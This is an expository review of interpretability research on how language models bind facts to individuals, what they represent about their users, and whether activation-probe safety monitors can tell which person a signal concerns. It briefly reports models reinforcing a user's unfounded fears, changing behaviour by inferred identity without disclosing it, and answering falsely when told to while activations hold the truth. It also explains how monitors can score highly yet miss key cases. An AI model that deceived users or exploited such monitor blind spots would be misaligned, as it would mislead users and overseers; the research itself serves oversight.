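In the example, swapping the cities' tags would make the model answer that Alice lives in Paris. The fourth row is the most convincing because two swaps together restore the original answers, even though they change the vectors more than one swap does. After both swaps, each person's tag matches the right country again. If the edits had only damaged the network, a second edit would have made the answers worse.

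Feng and Steinhardt also altered the position signals that the rest of the network received, as if the two people had swapped places in the text, and the answers hardly changed. Once the model has written a tag into a vector, it can apparently match the tag without using the word's position.

These tags apply only within one text. "Pair 1" might belong to Alice in one conversation and to a stranger in the next, so a tag distinguishes individuals without identifying them. Feng and Steinhardt found tags in every sufficiently large model from two families, and tags from one task worked in others. In one question-answering task, however, they found that the model used a different method.

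### Retrieval by order, by word and by pointer

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) later described the tags in more detail, as ordering IDs that mark an entity as the first or second of its type, whatever word names it. In the example, the vector at "Shanghai" would hold both the city and a copy of the label "first person". When someone asks about Alice, the final token of the question receives the same label. An attention head matches the two labels through its queries and keys, then retrieves the city through its values. Similarly, *Objects as Addresses* found that queries and keys in vision transformers distinguished two zebras better than values did.

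Matching can also rely on the words themselves. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) found separate components for order and for word identity in the space where queries are compared with keys.

With two or three pairs, order explains the models' answers well. With more, it doesn't. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed an experiment that separates three ways of finding an answer. It uses two texts of the following kind:

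- **Original:** Alice lives in Shanghai, Bob in Paris, Carol in Lima and Dan in Cairo. Where does Dan live?
- **Donor:** Bob lives in Shanghai, Alice in Lima, Carol in Paris and Dan in Cairo. Where does Alice live?

Just before the model retrieves the answer, the researchers replace the vector of the original text's last token with the one from the donor text. The model then completes its answer from the original text, and the city it names reveals what the donor vector contained:

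| Content of the donor vector | Answer |
|---|---|
| "The second person in the list" (positional) | Paris |
| "The person called Alice" (lexical) | Shanghai |
| A pointer to the word "Lima" (reflexive) | Lima |
| Nothing relevant | Cairo |

To check whether the model answered "Lima" because the donor vector already contained the finished answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used donor texts whose answer did not appear in the original text. The model did not produce that answer, which is consistent with the vector carrying a pointer to something missing from the original text. When they copied the vector from one layer later, after retrieval, the model did produce the answer.

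Language models need pointers to answer some questions. In "Alice lives in Shanghai", the model processes "Alice" before it reaches "Shanghai", so the vector at "Alice" can't contain the city. A search for a person whose vector contains Shanghai would find nobody. To find who lives in Shanghai, the model has to use "Shanghai" to obtain a pointer to Alice and then follow it back.

All nine models in the study, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, mixed the three methods. In lists of 20 groups, the smallest Gemma model relied almost entirely on order for the first and last groups. In the middle of the list, order accounted for only about 20% of its answers, and many others named something from a nearby group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised this in a formula for the score of group $i$:

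$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

The three methods select groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. Order contributes a bell curve $\mathcal{N}$, so groups near the correct one also gain some score. The curve's width $\sigma$ is greatest towards the middle of the list. The other two terms each add score to only one group, and their weights also vary along the list. The formula's predictions matched the model's answer probabilities with a score of 0.95, where 1 means identical. A formula that used only exact position scored 0.44, worse than giving every group the same probability (0.50).

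Two results also suggest that order becomes imprecise. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) found that the address in a question's vector gives the position of a fact rather than a person, and that addresses are closer together in the middle of a list. If Alice has two facts and Bob has one, Bob's fact would be number three, although he is the second person. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) disrupted the signal that CodeLlama-13B uses to track objects put into boxes. In about 80% of the resulting errors, the model named an object one position away from the right one.

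A single number for each pair is also not enough when a person has several attributes. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts that give, for example, each person's birthplace and current home. In two 8-billion-parameter models, the vectors for these places formed a grid, with one direction for the person's number and another for the relation's number. Two to five dimensions were enough to recover both. Moving a vector to another cell changed the model's answer to match, while comparable changes along random directions had little or no effect. In Llama-3 8B, the grid was clearest in layers 10 to 20 of 32 and weaker in earlier and later layers.

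### When there are too many people

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many pairs a model can handle by giving 30 open models lists of arbitrary assignments and asking for one of them. They defined a model's limit as the number of pairs at which its accuracy fell below the midpoint between chance and its accuracy on a single pair. Among the 29 models that could handle one pair, the limit ranged from 3 to 24, the most the test could measure. The median was 3 for models with older training recipes and 16 for modern ones.

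Size alone didn't determine the limit. Across the Pythia models, it stayed between 3 and 6 from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, while Qwen2.5 reached the maximum with 3 billion. But in a finer test of models with up to about 3 billion parameters, doubling the parameters raised capacity by about 77%, and the advantage of modern recipes was no longer detectable. That test included only three modern models, so it can't show whether size or recipe matters more.

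Lists of arbitrary pairs are also harder than ordinary prose, where the story helps show who is who. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, compared models with 48 people on natural stories. Models with 410 million parameters matched people, and contemporary models did far better.

Another limit appears when one token has to hold facts about two people. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters and probed its vectors at layer 45 of 64. On tokens describing one character, Bob, they could decode both his character trait and that of Alice, the character before him. The two traits lay along largely separate directions, which they call the current-entity and prior-entity slots.

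The model used the slots to answer different kinds of questions. Bogdan and Lindsey changed Alice's trait either in the vectors at her own tokens or in the copy at Bob's tokens. Changing it at her own tokens altered the model's answer to whether anyone in the list was tall. Changing the copy had virtually no effect on that answer, although a probe could read the trait from it. The model did use the copy for questions about neighbours, such as who came after Alice.

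This may explain why many models struggled with the text "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The word "food" has to carry two bindings at once. Qwen3-32B barely beat chance when asked who prepared and who consumed each item, and much larger open models often failed too. Most models did almost perfectly when each person had a separate sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro handled the original wording, so the limit isn't inherent to language models.

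### Different depth profiles

These results place entity identity in early layers, and full names and binding in middle layers. Whether category comes last depends on the model. Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) studied two models with about a billion parameters each. They trained a classifier at every layer to tell ordinary sentences, such as "the dog is outside", from idioms, such as "bite the bullet". In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy rose to 97.5% and stayed there from layer 12 to the last layer, 16. In Gemma-3-1B, accuracy was highest at the input, at 85%, and fell close to chance by the end.

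The contrast is striking but rests on 40 sentences, so 97.5% means 39 correct answers and 85% means 34. Gemma's best score came from an average of fixed word vectors, before any attention. That score is a baseline for what the words alone reveal, and none of Gemma's later layers beat it. The classifier used only 15 dimensions per layer, chosen because they contributed most to the main directions of variation. The distinction could have moved to other dimensions, and the change with depth in Gemma may be in which dimensions vary most. Idioms and ordinary sentences are also categories of sentence, so the result provides little evidence about whether a model merges two people of the same kind.

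Abstraction doesn't always increase steadily with depth either. In informal experiments with short phrases, probes on the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B best recovered properties of single things, such as whether an apple is edible, in layers 2 to 7. They best recovered relations between two things in layers 8 to 12 and analogies between two pairs in layers 10 to 15. This order is consistent with each stage building on the one before.

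In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, however, relations and analogies were easiest to decode at layers 12 to 16, then became harder to decode before a second peak at layers 25 to 33. Qwen-2.5-72B, which also has 80 layers, showed the same double peak, while the much larger DeepSeek-V2.5 did not. This may be partly because the later layers gather information from further back in the text. When about 100 words of filler separated the phrase from the token under study, the phrase was easiest to decode near layer 35, close to the second peak. A deep layer can therefore hold a specific fact from earlier in the text, such as which two objects appeared, without any further abstraction.

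### Why a text model has to keep individuals

An image classifier that only has to output "car" can give two cars the same final vector without losing accuracy. But a language model predicts the next word only from the final vector of the last token, so if "Where does Alice live?" and "Where does Bob live?" produced the same vector there, the model would have to give both questions the same answer. Training penalises this whenever the correct continuations differ. The speech results fit this explanation, since networks trained to recognise speakers kept the differences between them.

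Text models therefore seem to differ from image networks that merge identical cars in their late layers. Entities that share a name remained separate in the last layer of all five models that Sakata and colleagues tested, and the binding experiments show that models use the difference between two people when they answer. The closest parallel among image networks may be iGPT, whose category groups faded near the output, much as different names for one entity become less alike in Llama-2. The last layers of both models have to produce the exact form of the next piece of the input.

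Other findings apply better to text models, which also start from surface similarity and use context to separate things that look the same. They also seem to store something's category and its individual identity in separate parts of a vector. But their mistakes may follow a different pattern. If a nurse pastes in notes on 20 patients, the studies of long lists suggest that the model is most likely to confuse a patient in the middle with the next one on the list. It is less clear whether it would also confuse two patients with the same diagnosis, because those studies did not vary how similar the people were.

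The model has to identify an individual only where it is about to write something that depends on who that individual is. In the smallest Gemma model, the information needed to find the answer built up at the last token in layers 16 to 18 of 26. After that, the late layers at Alice's name could lose the information about her city without affecting the answer. A probe that reads only those layers at her name might then detect a person but not which one.

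## What language models record about the user they are talking to

A language model can distinguish Alice from Bob by their names or their order in the text. Users often don't give a name, and many say nothing directly about themselves. Information about the user is still useful, since a child and a pensioner may need different answers to the same question. Researchers have looked inside models for signs of the user's age, gender, education and social position, and found them easily. But most of these experiments test for the kind of person who is writing, so they don't show whether a model distinguishes one user from similar users.

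### Reading a user's profile

In an early and influential study, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked with LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model. They needed conversations labeled with the user's characteristics, but no suitable collection of real ones existed, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat generate 13,900. Each had a label for one attribute: age (four groups), gender (two), education (three) or socioeconomic status (three). For example, they told the model that the user was male and asked for a conversation that reflected this.

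Researchers added the beginning of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", after the user's last message and recorded the residual state of its last token at every layer. Linear probes on these vectors were 94% to 98% accurate on held-out conversations, depending on the attribute. Probes on the last token of the user's message were 91% to 96% accurate.

Accuracy generally rose with depth, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes were picking up more than the raw text. However, the added sentence always ends with the same word, so its last token starts with the same vector in every conversation. Anything a probe learns about the user from that token must have reached it through attention. Accuracy would therefore rise with depth even if the model only collected revealing words from the conversation.

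Later studies found high accuracy at different depths. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, added the same kind of sentence after short introductions in which users either stated their group or gave no information. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probes reached 100% accuracy in the first half of the layers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, read the last token of the whole prompt. Their probes worked best about halfway through Magistral and GPT-OSS, and about four-fifths of the way through Qwen3 and OLMo2.

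### What steering changes

A linear probe's weights form a direction in the space of activations, and researchers can push a model along it. Chen and colleagues added a multiple of such a direction $v$ to the residual state while the model wrote its answer:

$$h' = h + N v$$

They used $N = 8$ at ten consecutive layers, starting with the 20th. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose best answer might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, steered towards opposite groups, and asked GPT-4 which answer fitted which group. Guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4 was right 93% to 100% of the time for directions from the probes on the user's message, and 80% to 93% of the time for directions from the more accurate probes on the added sentence.

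Steering could also change what the model presented as fact. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered it towards representing the user as having low socioeconomic status, it responded that no direct flights were available.

### Cues that users give without stating a group

Implicit personalisation is when a model adjusts its answers to a group the user never mentioned belonging to. Neplenbroek and colleagues studied this with 14,000 conversations built from templates, in which users asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some conversations covered only topics that people stereotypically associate with a particular group.

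After six rounds of conversation about stereotypically Asian topics, a probe on Gemma 2 9B labelled 98.8% of users as Asian, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 0 to 24.6%. The models hardly ever named the stereotyped group when users asked directly about their own demographics, but it could appear in other answers. For example, Llama filled a story about a festival "from my culture" with Korean street food and K-pop.

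Stereotypes sometimes outweighed what users had said about themselves. When users stated their gender and then discussed topics stereotypically associated with another gender, the probes on Llama indicated the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Steering the model towards the stated group largely corrected this. When users had not stated their group, Neplenbroek and colleagues steered towards the probe's "no information" class, and the models' answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

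A user's name or job also affects what the model records about their gender. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained their probes on users who stated their gender, race and class, then tested them on users who gave only a name. In Magistral, the probe separated typically male from typically female first names with an AUC of 0.989. For occupations, the gender signal closely followed the share of women in each job in US statistics, with rank correlations from 0.785 to 0.866 in the three larger models.

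The study also tested GPT-5 through its answers, since its activations are not public. GPT-5 declined over 98% of requests for career advice that began "as a man" or "as a woman". But it did recommend a career when its stored notes on the user mentioned a sport. It chose the stereotypically male job in 82.7% of cases when the sport was associated with men, and in 62.5% when it was associated with women.

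Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, connected such changes in answers to changes in activations. They wrote pairs of conversations on the same topics, one with cues associated with a group and one with neutral filler, and ended both with the same request for five films. At the last token of the request, they measured how far the cues had moved the residual state:

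$$s = \frac{\|h_{\text{cued}} - h_{\text{neutral}}\|}{\|h_{\text{request}}\|}$$

Here $h_{\text{request}}$ is the model's state when it receives the request without any conversation. They copied activations from one conversation to the other to find the layers that passed the cue's effect on to the output, then averaged $s$ over those layers.

Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the film recommendations of all five models, while cues associated with white users did not significantly change any model's recommendations. Where the recommendations changed, $s$ was usually larger for the pairs whose films differed more, with correlations of up to 0.87, but the correlation was weak where they did not change.

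Yan and colleagues then averaged the shifts for one attribute into a direction $v$ of length 1. To reduce its influence, they used the formula that removed speaker directions from speech models, with an adjustable strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(v^\top h)\,v$$

The largest reported effects for Qwen3-8B come from $\alpha = 5$, which reverses the component along $v$ and makes it four times as large. At that strength, the share of films with stereotypical links to the cued race fell by 12.8 percentage points in conversations that also contained age cues. Intervening along a random direction had almost no effect, and an instruction to ignore demographics had a smaller effect than intervening along $v$.

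Edits aimed at one attribute often affected the other as well. The targeted content fell significantly in seven of 18 combinations of model and attribute, and content linked to the user's other attribute stayed the same in only three of those seven.

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a study from the research organisation Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to extract a model's beliefs about its user from its activations, without relying on a fixed list of groups. The decoders did better than asking the model directly, worked in new contexts, and predicted how the model would behave after targeted edits. In one of their examples, a model infers that a user is paranoid and then reinforces unfounded fears.

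### A user model or a word model

A probe may detect only what a user's words are about, not anything the model has inferred about the user. Viegas (2024), who co-wrote the dashboard study, raised this problem in a talk. If someone writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe predicts that the user is wealthy. The model may have inferred something about the person, or the probe may be responding to the association between "Rolls-Royce" and wealth.

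Garg measured how much the words alone reveal in Chen and colleagues' conversations. The surface floor came from a classifier that used only counts of word and letter sequences. The last column shows its accuracy when Garg trained it on conversations from GPT-3.5 and tested it on those from LLaMa2Chat:

| Attribute | Probe on added sentence | Probe on user's message | Words of whole conversation | Words of user's turns | Words, new source |
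|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Every probe on the added sentence scored within the margin of error of the word classifier, and every probe on the user's message scored below the classifier. The published accuracies therefore can't establish whether LLaMa2Chat has a model of its user. GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat wrote the conversations to display the attribute, so probes would get similar scores even if the model represented its user very well.

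Garg attributes part of the floor to the writing style of the model that produced the conversations, since accuracy drops when the source changes. This explanation doesn't fit gender well. A word classifier trained and tested only on LLaMa2Chat's conversations also scored just 0.77 on gender, so gender seems harder to identify in those conversations whatever the training data. Classifiers trained and tested the same way scored 0.93 on age and 0.97 on socioeconomic status, so changing the source lowered accuracy on those attributes by 5 to 7 points.

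Successful steering doesn't settle the question, because pushing the activations towards whatever "Rolls-Royce" and "yacht" have in common could make an answer more suitable for a rich user even if the model had never attributed wealth to anyone. Yan and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. Their cues have topics of their own, so the change in films might be a response to those topics, and they don't claim that the model first infers who the user is.

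A text model's only information about the user is the user's words, so no test can fully remove the effect of wording. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti instead tested their probes on first names, which the training data had not linked to gender. A classifier that only counts words, trained on sentences such as "I'm a woman", would not learn to associate "Connor" with men, so its AUC should be close to 0.5. The probes' AUC was 0.989, which shows that the model connects typical first names with the same direction as a stated gender.

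The probes' training data also distinguished the user's attributes from other people's. A typical prompt said that the user was poor and "my neighbor is rich", so a probe that responded to any mention of wealth would fail. The probes still worked on new sentences of this kind, including one in which a poor Black man gives a pregnant user his seat. But the tests on names and jobs used only first-person statements. Ruling out simple word association there too would require comparing "I'm a nurse" with "my neighbor is a nurse".

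Probes that work on stated attributes may still fail on real conversations. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, used about 27,000 conversations between real users and chatbots and about 31,000 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. Their labels were the model's own beliefs about the user, obtained by asking it multiple-choice questions.

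Probes trained on prompts with an explicit cue at the start had F1 scores of 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on the collected conversations. Probes trained on such conversations reached 0.70 to 0.72.

Part of this gap may come from the labels. The correct answer was the stated attribute for the prompts with cues, but for the conversations it was the model's own multiple-choice answer, which could be a weak guess. Even so, a probe trained on "I am a 16-year-old" may not recognise a teenager who never mentions an age.

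### Why a profile is not an individual

Even if the objection about wording were fully answered and probes could read a model's true beliefs about a user's age, gender, education and status, they would identify only a profile that many users share. Chen and colleagues' groups allow $4 \times 2 \times 3 \times 3 = 72$ profiles. If a service had a million users spread evenly over them, nearly 14,000 people would share each one. Probes could score perfectly on all four attributes even if the model represented everyone with the same profile in the same way.

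The experiment with names shows the difference between identifying a user and categorizing one. A name is among the most individual things a user can reveal, but the probe only classifies Connor as probably a man. Two Connors get the same result, and so do Connor and Jake if both names are equally typical of men. The model may also represent each Connor separately, but a gender probe can't detect that.

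A longer list of attributes makes the groups smaller. Holmov and colleagues used 13 attributes, including political orientation, emotional state and trust in AI, which allow almost 2.8 million combinations. In practice they distinguish far fewer groups, because the directions for intent, trust, tolerance of errors and friendliness were nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91.

Even a combination of attributes that fitted only one user would not behave like an identity, because it would change when that user went from calm to angry. To show that a model represents individuals, an experiment would need to find a signal that differs between two users with the same attributes and stays stable when one user changes topic or mood. Voice researchers have suitable data for this kind of test, with many recordings of each speaker saying different things. The equivalent here would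 be several conversations from each of many users, including users who closely resemble one another.

### Looking for more than a profile

*User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes users by their knowledge, intent, emotions and beliefs, and divides each into narrower types. The study found that models represent these traits in coherent subspaces with a few dimensions each, rather than along one generic "user" direction. Positions in these subspaces predicted whether a model would refuse a request, and moving the activations changed the profile the model inferred.

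A subspace can hold finer distinctions than a single direction. For example, one direction can only rank users from novice to expert, whereas two or three dimensions could also separate an expert in medicine from an expert in law. But these are still types of user, and the finding would hold even if two doctors with the same intent, mood and beliefs occupied the same point.

In Holmov and colleagues' study, most of what the model recorded was common to all users. They compressed the model's beliefs about each user into 128 numbers and found that these vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 to their centre. If a vector has a similarity of 0.9 to the centre, the share of its squared length that points elsewhere is

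$$1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$$

Holmov and colleagues describe the centre as a default user (male, European, middle-income and apolitical, though the models weren't confident of any of these) and call the remaining 20% or so user-specific. That remainder includes every difference between conversations, including age, gender and the other attributes the vectors were trained to encode. At most, this 20% or so could represent individuals, but the finding doesn't show that any of it does.

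Yan and colleagues found differences between conversations that share a category. When a conversation contained cues for two attributes, such as race and gender, they tried to rebuild its shift from the shifts that each set of cues produced separately:

$$v_{\text{both}} \approx a\,v_{\text{race}} + b\,v_{\text{gender}}$$

On average, the error was 35% of the shift's length. Using the two shifts from another conversation with the same race and gender raised the error to about 90%. The shift therefore depends heavily on the particular conversation and little on race and gender. But each conversation had its own scenario and selection of cues, so differences in subject matter could produce this result. Separating the effect of the person from that of the topic would require a second conversation from the same imagined person, which the data don't include.

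### Shared and individual shifts

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PerFit*, started from the writing and ratings of real users. For each user, they gave Llama2-7B a set of requests, once alone and once with relevant examples from that user's history. The average difference between the residual states at the last token is the user's personalisation vector. Each vector $v_i$ is the sum of an average over all users and an individual deviation:

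$$v_i = \bar{v} + d_i$$

Any set of vectors can be split this way, but Liu and colleagues found that the shared part $\bar{v}$ is large. Adding personal history moves the model in much the same direction for everyone, with individual users spread around that shared shift. In five of their six tasks, between one and four dimensions explained 80% of the variation. That variation includes the shared shift, however, so the result is weak evidence of how many dimensions are needed to describe the differences between users. Explaining 95% took between 12 and 368 dimensions.

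Users' vectors differed little in the early and middle layers and spread apart in the later ones, and the shared shift had disappeared in the last layer. In the scene with identical cars, by contrast, late layers made two individuals more alike. But Liu and colleagues attribute the spread among users to both personal style and the demands of the task. They also measured it in raw units, and vectors in deep layers are often longer, which would increase the spread by itself.

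Random text of the same length as the user's history caused a much smaller shift, so length doesn't explain the effect. Another user's history would be a stricter comparison, because it would show whether the model responds to this person or to any coherent set of examples. Some of the variation between users was due to missing data. In a task on titles for academic papers, the ten users whose shifts differed most from the shared one had requests with missing or incomplete abstracts.

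Liu and colleagues used the same split to personalise a model. They trained a small adjustment on everyone's data and then a further one for each user. On a film-labelling task, accuracy was 46.6% with only the shared adjustment and 63.0% with both. On a news-categorisation task, adding the per-user adjustment raised accuracy less, from 79.2% to 81.8%.

This is the best evidence among these studies that information about a particular user can improve a model's output. The researchers trained and stored a separate adjustment for each person, so the result shows that a model can be adapted to individuals, but not that it can tell them apart unaided in a conversation. An adjustment for one film fan might also work well for another with similar taste. Swapping the adjustments of two such users would show how specific each adjustment is to its user.

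### A new user, or a famous one

People sometimes share an account, and a parent may hand a phone to a child mid-conversation. A model that represented individuals should treat the later messages as coming from someone else. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that a user's stated attributes stayed readable for more than five turns with little decline, which is useful unless someone new has taken over, in which case it is harmful.

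Neplenbroek and colleagues' conversations with conflicting cues are partly analogous to a change of user. The probes' predictions often shifted from the group the user had stated to the one suggested by stereotypes, although the user was the same person throughout. If a mother handed the conversation to her son, a similar shift would show that the model had updated its estimates of age and gender, but not that it had detected a new person. A better experiment would switch between two users with the same profile and check whether the model stopped applying the first user's preferences to the second. It would also need a control in which one user changes the subject just as abruptly, since a change of topic could produce the same signal.

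Holmov and colleagues cite a related Transluce study, *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026), which found that leading models change their behaviour according to the user's inferred identity but rarely mention doing so. The finding reveals less about how models treat individuals if "identity" also covers types of people. A model that treats a prominent politician differently from other users may be drawing on what it learned about that politician in training, or it may treat all powerful people the same way. Comparing how it treats two politicians of similar rank and fame would help to separate these explanations.

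Even a clear result for famous people would not extend to ordinary users, because the model has never read about them. When language models write out names from their internal vectors, they sometimes replace a little-known person with someone else of the same kind. Anything specific to an unknown user has to come from the conversation or stored notes.

Most of these experiments may also have missed such details because they read only the last token of the text. Suppose a user mentions a penicillin allergy and, ten messages later, asks for a film recommendation. The allergy is irrelevant to that request, so the representation at the last token may omit it and look the same as for any other user of that age. The information can remain at the tokens where the user mentioned the allergy, and attention can retrieve it if the user later asks about antibiotics. Finding only a general profile at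 the last token is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost information about the individual.

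## Testing whether a safety monitor can tell one person from a group

Some safety monitors are probes that read a language model's activations while it answers. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probes add little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites evidence that such probes can detect high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read the text. But a probe may detect that a conversation involves a child or a threat without detecting which person this applies to. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out that a monitor with an AUC of 0.998 may still not be identifying malicious content.

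### A child, a danger and a belief

Suppose a monitor should trigger extra protection when the user is a child. A twelve-year-old who asks about fractions and a mother who wants to explain fractions to her twelve-year-old both write about children and homework, but the monitor should trigger only for the first user.

*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem using text rather than activations. A language model judged whether the current speaker was under 18 in Chinese conversations where nobody stated an age. It had to tell whether each clue described the speaker at present or a parent, a child, a quoted source or the speaker's own past. With a direct prompt, about 17% of the users it labelled as minors were adults. A system that also retrieved similar cases and required a quotation for each direct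 clue reduced this to about 6%.

The conversations were synthetic, and many of the adults in them were students or people preparing for exams. The scores combine all adults, so they don't show how often the system mistook a parent for a child. Text alone may also not be enough to tell an adult from a child. On 40 conversations chosen to include many hard ones, 50 human readers were right 72.6% of the time on average.

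A monitor for users in danger has a similar problem. For example, an older man who lives alone might ask how to send money abroad. Scammers often target people like him, so a model may associate his profile with fraud. Another man with the same profile might ask the same question but add that a caller has threatened him. Only the second man has disclosed a danger, and he needs a different answer. The studies of user profiles described earlier don't test this distinction, because their labels record which group a user belongs to, not what has happened to them.

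The same question applies to beliefs. A monitor for delusions should respond differently to a user who writes that the neighbours are poisoning her tea than to a user who writes that her mother believes this about the neighbours.

There is some evidence that models respond differently to "I believe" and "they believe." In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions along with a wrong answer that either the user or a third person believed. The models agreed with the wrong answer more often when the user believed it, with an average difference of 13.6%. In Llama 3.1 8B, neither phrasing had much effect on the predictions that the researchers read from each layer until about layer 24 of 32. After that, "I believe" changed the predictions more.

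However, the two versions use different pronouns, so a probe could separate them by detecting "I" rather than who holds the belief. Wang and colleagues also copied activations between prompts, but only between those with an opinion and those without one. That experiment shows that the opinion affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the model uses a representation of whose opinion it is.

Two older studies also compared how models handle different people's beliefs. In *Belief in the Machine* (2024), models handled false beliefs correctly about 80.7% of the time when the believer was called James or Mary, but 54.4% when the believer was the user. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) decoded a story character's belief separately from that of an all-knowing observer. Neither the character nor the observer was the user, so the result doesn't show that a probe can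 separate a user's own belief from someone else's belief that the user reports.

### How a monitor can score 95% and still guess

An invented example shows why an ordinary test can miss the problem. A company has 1,000 test conversations for a monitor that should flag users who are children. In 900 of them, the user is the only person mentioned, so any sign of a child comes from the user. The other 100 mention one child and one adult, and the user is the child in 50 of these.

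Suppose the monitor always detects whether a child is involved but never detects who the child is. It is right on all 900 simple conversations. It flags all of the other 100 and is right on 50, which gives

$$\frac{900 + 50}{1000} = 95\%$$

On the 100 conversations where the distinction matters, the first monitor does no better than a coin toss. Suppose a better monitor can usually identify the child, and gets 98% of the simple conversations and 90% of these 100 right. Its overall score is 97.2%, only 2.2 points higher than the first monitor's, even though it scores 40 points higher on the 100 conversations. The company would see the larger gap only if it reported those conversations separately.

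A real experiment found a similar pattern with a different shortcut. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) tested whether the language model Qwen3.6 could identify whom a speaker was addressing in a virtual environment with several users. The model was right 99.5% of the time when the speaker faced the person addressed, but only 9.2% of the time when the speaker faced someone else. If speakers faced someone else in one turn out of 20, the model would still score 95% overall. Warning the model that the speaker's direction might be misleading raised the 9.2% only to 15.0%.

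### Probes that link facts to people

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, developed a monitor that extracts whole statements, such as "Greg is a nurse", from a model's activations. They tested it on Tulu-2-13B, a 40-layer language model, with texts about two people. Each person had a name, a country, an occupation and a favourite food, so each text contained six facts to recover. The method has three steps:

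1. At layer 20, apply four category probes to every token. One looks for names and the others for countries, occupations and foods. Each returns a value, such as "nurse", or nothing.
2. At layer 15, measure how strongly each country, occupation and food is linked to each name.
3. Assign each value to the name with the strongest link.

The second step relies on the binding tags that an earlier study by Feng and Steinhardt had found, which mark a person and that person's attributes as a pair. To find the relevant directions, the researchers moved the tags of both pairs to their midpoint, so that the model could no longer tell the pairs apart. They then measured how small simultaneous changes to a name and a country affected the model's chance of giving the right answer. The 50 directions with the strongest joint effect, out of 5,120 dimensions, give the strength of the link between tokens $s$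 and $t$:

$$d(s,t) = h_s^\top U S^2 U^\top h_t$$

Here $h_s$ and $h_t$ are the residual states, $U$ contains the 50 directions, and $S$ gives more weight to those with larger effects. This expression has the same form as the quadratic same-object probe, but it measures whether two words belong to one person instead of whether two patches belong to one car.

The table shows how often each method recovered all six facts. The number in brackets is the average overlap, the number of facts that appear in both the true list and the recovered list divided by the number that appear in either:

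| Text | Propositional probe | Same probe with 50 random directions | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 97% (0.99) | 0% (0.33) | 100% (1.00) |
| Short stories | 55% (0.90) | 0% (0.32) | 93% (0.98) |
| Stories in Spanish | 26% (0.78) | 0% (0.29) | 40% (0.78) |

The column for random directions is a real counterpart to the invented monitor. On simple sentences, each category probe found the right values in at least 99% of texts, but without useful links between those values, the full method never got all six facts right. Its overlap of 0.33 matches the result of assigning everything to the same person. Three facts would be right, three would be wrong and three true ones would be missing, giving 3/9.

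The researchers trained the probes only on simple sentences, so the results for stories show that the probes partly transfer to new wording. Some of the errors come from the category probes. In the Spanish stories, the food probe found the right foods in only 58% of texts, so the score could not have exceeded 58% even with perfect links.

The links also affect the model's answers. When Feng and colleagues swapped the 50-dimensional parts of two people's activations, the model usually gave each person the other's country. Swapping random directions did not have this effect.

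Asking the model directly works better than the probe on ordinary texts, but its answers can be wrong even when its activations contain the right facts. When the model was told to "Always answer the opposite", asking it recovered all six facts in 7% of simple texts, while the probe recovered them in 98%. Gender stereotypes also affected the probe less than the model's answers, but the probe still did better when a person's gender fitted the stereotype for their job. Assumptions about a category can therefore influence the links as well as the answers.

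The method has several limits as a monitor:

- It recognises only fixed lists of values, with between 14 and 60 entries each.
- With three people, the measure did not clearly separate the second person from the third, although exchanging their tags still worked.
- Word order affects it. For texts that introduce Alice and Bob and then give the country of "the latter" before that of "the former", it got both countries right 44% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Forcing it to assign one country to each person raised this to 76%.
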